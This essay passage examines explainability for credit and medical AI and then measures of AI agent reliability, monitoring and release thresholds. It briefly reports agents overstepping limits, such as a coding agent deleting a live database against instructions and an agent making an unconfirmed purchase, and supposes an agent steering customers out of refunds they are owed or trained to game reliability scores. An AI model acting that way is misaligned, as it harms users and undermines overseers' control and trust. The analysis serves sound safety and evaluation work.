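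The best reply to Rudin is that her premise about accuracy does not extend to raw text. A lender cannot use a simple list of rules to interpret a letter in which a self-employed applicant explains why her income fell last year. But the lender could use a language model to extract the facts from the letter and link each one to the sentence it came from, then use an interpretable formula to make the decision. This would leave out anything in the letter that the formula has no variable for, and the lender would have to test on past loans how much the omission worsens its decisions. I expect the tradeoff to be worthwhile in most consumer lending, because staff can check the extracted facts and the applicant can get the true reasons for the decision.

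### Tested accuracy instead of explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. Theories about why treatments work have often been wrong. London argues that medicine should therefore rely on careful tests of whether a system is accurate and reliable for a particular task. Requiring an explanation could deprive patients of a more accurate system for the sake of an explanation that may be false.

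A well-known pneumonia study, described in Caruana and colleagues' *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), shows both the strength of this argument and its main weakness. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die. A neural network was more accurate than a simple statistical formula, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.77. But another model trained on the same data, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. The hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this extra care saved lives. A model that sent such patients home would have looked accurate on the old records, but using it would have killed people. The researchers feared that the neural network had learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use it.

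Caruana and colleagues later built a model that adds up a separate curve for each factor and for some pairs of factors. It also reached about 0.86, and doctors could see the asthma effect and remove it. The first interpretable formula had been less accurate, and it took years of further research to develop one that avoided this loss.

London could rightly answer that a proper trial on new patients would have exposed the fault. But lenders don't find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. Suppose a bank lends to 700 of 1,000 applicants and 665 repay. If 60 of the 300 it refused would have repaid, the model was right about 905 people, or 90.5%. If 240 would have repaid, it was right about only 725, or 72.5%. The bank's records would be the same in both cases. To find out, it could lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but that costs money. Tested accuracy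 is therefore a weaker substitute for reasons in credit than in medicine.

A refused applicant also has a different purpose from a patient, who mainly wants a treatment that works. The applicant may want to correct an error in her own file, and good average results for other people don't help her do that.

### The case against explanations added afterwards

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam share Rudin's distrust of explanations added afterwards but, like London, recommend thorough testing instead. They discuss heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a model. A bright area near the heart shows that this part of the image mattered, but not whether the model was responding to a sign of pneumonia or to the ordinary outline of the heart. Doctors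 tend to assume that it used the feature they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues think such methods can help developers find faults in a model, but should not reassure a doctor about a single patient.

The explanation of a credit score can have the same fault. If it lists "address" as the main factor, the applicant may think she has moved too often, when the model lowered her score because of her neighbourhood. She can change how often she moves, but scoring her by neighbourhood might be illegal discrimination.

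This objection is strong against explanations that only rank factors, but weaker against a specific claim such as "you would have been approved with €300 more a month", because the lender or a regulator can test that claim by rerunning the model. General testing also cannot replace reasons where the law gives each applicant a right to them. Ghassemi and colleagues wrote about doctors' use of AI and did not set out to answer that legal question.

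### Amodei and his critics

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers could learn to see inside black-box models instead of avoiding them. He compares the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan of a model, and would bet on reaching it within five to ten years. Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. His main worry is that very powerful models will arrive before anyone can check them for deception, but he also calls opacity "literally a legal blocker" in areas such as mortgage assessments, where the law requires explanations.

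That is too strong for the rules described above, which require true reasons for the decision but not an understanding of every computation inside the model. A lender may be able to find those reasons by changing the inputs. Even a full scan of the model would not be enough, because the CJEU rejected a detailed description of every step as an explanation for customers. Someone would still have to reduce the scan to a few sentences that CK could use.

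Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that such a scan is possible. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that large models are too complex to reduce to mechanisms a person can follow, and that years of work have produced little of practical use. They would rather study broad patterns in a model's activity. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, expects the methods to help but not to give high confidence on their own, so he would combine them with tests of behaviour.

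Anthropic's published results so far fit Nanda's view best. Its researchers have traced real causes inside a model, but their method is too slow and fails too often for a lender that has to explain hundreds of refusals a day.

Amodei opposes a legal requirement to scan models at this stage, because the methods are too new for a law to specify what companies should do. He would require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. For credit, lawmakers could act before scans are ready by requiring a lender that uses a black-box model to publish how much less accurate an interpretable model would be on the same applications. This is close to a milder proposal that Rudin also makes.

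## Reliability of agents that carry out tasks

A loan officer can read a model's output before she acts on it. But an agent carries out the task itself by looking up records, sending messages and changing files, so a mistake can take effect before anyone sees it. In 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. The same year OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

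In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues cite both incidents as evidence that an agent's average success rate is a poor guide to how it will behave in use. They propose twelve further measures and use them to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The measures cover consistency and calibration but not groundedness or interpretability.

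### Requirements borrowed from safety engineering

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University surveyed how engineers judge reliability in fields such as aviation, nuclear power, cars and railways. They found the same four concerns in each field, often under different names.

| Dimension | Question about an agent | Example from engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does it behave the same way when it repeats a task? | American aviation rules require flight-critical software to run deterministically |
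| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Car safety standards cover sensor limits that cause failures even when every part works as designed |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | The American nuclear regulator models thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail |
| Safety | How much harm does it do when it fails? | American aviation aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours |

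"Safety" here concerns the damage an agent does while carrying out a legitimate task, not whether it would help a criminal.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues do not estimate this probability for agents. Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a failure, since an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route. Nobody can list all the tasks an agent will face, and the websites, tools and data it uses keep changing. Experience in other industries is a good reason to measure these four properties, but a high score is not the kind of guarantee that comes with a certified flight computer.

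### The tests

The study used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require several steps of web browsing, coding or reading files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

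Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models do not offer that setting, so some of the variation in those models may come from ordinary sampling. They then changed the conditions in three ways:

- GPT-4o reworded each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors and abbreviations.
- The test software made 20% of calls to tools go wrong, for example with a timeout or a server error.
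- The tools returned the same information in a different format, such as "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00".

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also read the run records and marked any rule violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The main measure of consistency concerns whether repeated runs have the same outcome. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, then:

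outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

| Successes in five runs | p | Score for the task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.04 |

An agent that always fails gets the same score as one that always succeeds, because the measure is meant to be separate from accuracy. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. One always completes the same 60 of 100 tasks and scores 1, so a company can give the other 40 to its staff. The other has a 60% chance on every task, so nobody knows in advance which ones it will get wrong. It would score 0.04 over very many runs, but would average 0.23 over only five, because some tasks would succeed or fail nearly every time by luck. Scores from five runs are therefore slightly too high.

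A company usually needs an agent to succeed every time. If each run independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Raising that to 90% requires about a 98% chance on each run. An agent with a 90% chance per run also has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, so a developer who reports the best of five attempts could make it look almost perfect.

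An agent's average accuracy over many tasks also does not show how consistently it completes each one. An agent with 90% accuracy might always complete nine tasks in ten and always fail the tenth. It would then succeed five times in a row on 90% of the tasks. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, therefore include the share of tasks on which every run succeeds as a measure of consistency. This share is more useful to a buyer than outcome consistency, because an agent cannot raise it by failing every time. They also check that each run leaves the stored records correct and has no side effects.

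### What changed in 24 months

The table compares the oldest model in the study, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, with GPT-5.5 from April 2026. The scores are averages over the two sets of tasks and come from the study's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Calibration is 1 minus the expected calibration error, and predictability is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better in every row.

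| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 71.1% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Consistency, all measures | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Safety | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that it rose only slightly across all 15 models in 24 months, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely any on GAIA.

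The raw increases make reliability's lag behind accuracy look larger than it is, because Claude 3 Haiku had much more room to improve in accuracy. GPT-5.5 closed 65% of Claude 3 Haiku's gap to perfect accuracy and 48% of its gap to perfect reliability. But nearly all of the gain in reliability came from predictability, and consistency did not improve.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Some of this improvement may reflect higher accuracy, as it did when Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with the ordinary reward. But if GPT-5.5 had always reported 100% confidence, its calibration score would have equalled its accuracy, 0.71. It scored 0.89, so it must have reported less than 100% confidence on at least some tasks.

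Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying failures. An airline that passed the cases where the model was least confident to its staff would have gained almost nothing, except with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which would have given a modest gain.

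Outcome consistency stayed low, with averages from 0.55 to 0.87. GPT-5.5's score of 0.71 implies that about 30% to 45% of tasks succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Results also depended heavily on the type of task. GPT-5.5's overall consistency score is 0.61 on one set of tasks and 0.84 on the other, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. Another likely reason is that weak models fail the same tasks every time. According to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, the model succeeded on only 20.5% of its attempts at the airline tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.76.

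The agents were more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them. For example, an agent might look up a booking, check the fare rules and issue a refund, but on the next run check the rules before looking up the booking. The two runs match perfectly on the types of action but score only 0.33 on their order. This swap is harmless, but issuing the refund before checking the rules would matter. Costs also varied widely between runs, mostly on GAIA.

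### What the robustness and safety scores leave out

Faults in the tools seemed to cause little trouble, and eight of the 15 models had a fault robustness of 1.00. The test may have been too easy, because in the published pseudocode the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so a fault would reach the agent in about 2% of calls rather than 20%.

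Rewording the tasks caused more trouble. Prompt robustness, which is accuracy on reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals and capped at 1, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Several models did much worse on reworded GAIA questions, while rewording airline requests had little effect on most of the leading models. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an airline request allows only a few valid sequences of actions, but an agent that misreads a research question may start with the wrong search and build on it.

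The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the results are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. But the safety score is itself an average, so an agent that makes a minor error on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that causes severe harm on 1% of them. An airline should ask for the number of severe violations as well as the safety score.

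The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It covers two sets of tasks and uses one agent design for each, although the software around a model can affect its reliability. GPT-4o judged safety and may have made mistakes. There are only 26 airline tasks, so each one changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. The team also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers in a file on the test computer and on websites that host copies of the questions. Before the final tests, the team removed the answers from the file and blocked the common websites.

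### Whether more capable agents will be reliable anyway

Until agents are nearly perfect, their reliability needs separate tests, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Some people may object that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and that it is also calibrated if it always claims to be certain. But they reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep devising harder ones.

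If an agent's accuracy is 80%, the share of tasks it completes in all of five runs can be anywhere between 33% and 80%. It is 33% if every task has the same chance of failure, and 80% if the agent always fails the same fifth of the tasks. At 99% accuracy, the range is only 95% to 99%, so accuracy already gives most of the information. Measuring accuracy alone may therefore become enough for simple, repetitive work as agents improve, but companies will probably also give better agents harder work, where accuracy is lower again.

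An agent that is highly accurate on fixed tests still needs robustness tests. It might complete every task in its original wording but fail when a customer makes a typing error.

### More autonomy, stricter requirements

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents should have to be more reliable the more autonomously they act. A programmer who uses a coding assistant reads its suggestions before accepting them, so a bad suggestion usually wastes only some time. They think this is why such assistants became popular despite their flaws. If nobody reviews the output, every failure reaches the customer. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works without review.

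Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day and gets 100 wrong. If an employee checks each decision and catches 80% of the errors, 20 wrong decisions reach customers. Without the check, the agent would have to be right 98% of the time to achieve the same result. This benefit depends on the employee actually checking. In the trivia experiment described earlier, people accepted plainly stated answers nearly 90% of the time, and an employee who did the same with refunds would catch few errors. A company should measure how many errors its reviewers catch before it relies on them to make up for a less reliable agent.

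The company may also have to pay for the agent's mistakes. Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay damages.

Rabanser and colleagues regard reliability as necessary but not sufficient for deployment. An agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing a goal that its user does not share. For example, an airline's agent might persuade customers to give up refunds they are owed, and do so in the same way every time. Developers could also train an agent to score well on the measures without fixing what makes it fail. How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on who checks its work, as the example of coding assistants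 shows.

### Grounded actions

The closest the study comes to groundedness is a rule for GAIA that forbids made-up information. For an agent, groundedness should also cover what it does. A refund of €240 is grounded if the booking shows that the customer paid €240, the fare rules allow a refund, and the customer asked for it. A tester could calculate:

action support = supported actions that change something ÷ all actions that change something

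τ-bench itself marks a task as successful if the final database matches the expected one. An agent that never looked at the fare rules but happened to issue the right refund would pass. Its action would still be ungrounded, and it might issue a wrong refund to the next customer.

Unlike a claim, an action also needs permission. If a web page contains the words "refund approved", an agent can cite the page as evidence that those words appear there, but not as authority to pay the refund. Pan and colleagues similarly distinguish between what an agent has come across, what it has verified and what it is allowed to do. They recommend using separate software to check permissions, so that the agent can't bypass the rules.

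Another problem with long tasks is that an agent may use its own notes as a source. If an airline's agent wrongly writes "customer has gold status" at the second step and grants a free upgrade at the ninth, the note supports the upgrade, so a useful check has to trace the claim of gold status back to the airline's customer record.

### Explained actions

A log of an agent's actions shows what it did but not why. Pan and colleagues include the model's written reasoning in their definition of reliability. Under their definition, an agent fails if it gives a correct answer with unsound reasoning, and succeeds if it stops to ask for help when information is missing. They also warn that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model actually reached its decision.

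An auditor can test a suspected cause of an agent's action in the same way as for a single answer, by changing one fact and rerunning the model, but the test is harder to set up. The auditor first has to restore all the records to their state before the action, using a copy of the booking system so that the test does not cancel real bookings. An agent that varies the order of its actions may also fail to reach the same decision point on each run. Poor consistency therefore makes an agent's actions harder to explain, as it does with a lender's decisions.

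### Setting a threshold for release

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a closed trial to real work. Neither they nor Pan and colleagues say what the minimums should be. The right figure depends on the harm a failure would do. But Pan and colleagues say that any claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions and evidence from the exact system in use. For example, an airline might allow its agent to refund the wrong amount in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests made in English through its current booking system.

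Strict thresholds need a lot of testing. If a tester sees no failures in n independent runs, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is roughly:

highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ n

Showing that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Running each of the 26 airline tasks five times gives 130 runs, and even if none failed, they would only rule out failure rates above about 2.3%. This figure is optimistic because repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent.

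Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on difficult conditions, such as corrupted records or misleading web pages, to find rare failures sooner. The failure rate in these tests is not the rate to expect in normal use. A company that cannot run enough tests can instead limit the agent's authority, for example by having an employee approve every large refund. Pan and colleagues would keep irreversible actions behind such controls until experience in real use shows that the controls work.

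### Monitoring after release

Once an agent is in use, the company should record how much work it does as well as how often it fails. Pan and colleagues report that from December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo's self-driving cars in California left autonomous mode 224 times and Pony AI's 43 times. But Waymo had the lower rate, 0.083 per 1,000 miles compared with 0.225 for Pony AI, because its cars drove much further. An agent's work could be measured in hours or tool calls instead of miles. Published reports of AI incidents usually don't state how much work the system did, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

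Monitoring should also stop harmful actions before they take effect. Pan and colleagues propose responses that escalate with the risk, from extra logging to pausing the agent, asking a person, blocking the action or isolating the system. The company should count the dangerous actions this process misses and the harmless ones it interrupts. If staff receive too many false alarms, they may start approving requests without reading them.

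Pan and colleagues recommend that any change to the model, the instructions or a tool be followed by retesting whatever it affects and comparing the failure rate before and after. They recommend the same for changes an agent makes to itself, and would have a person confirm the important ones.

Adding a second agent to check the first may help less than expected, because agents built on the same model often fail together. If the first makes a serious error on 10% of tasks and the second misses 10% of those errors, 1% of tasks end with an undetected error. If the second misses 80% of them because it tends to make the same errors, the figure rises to 8%. A company should therefore test the pair together, on tasks that the first agent is known to get wrong.
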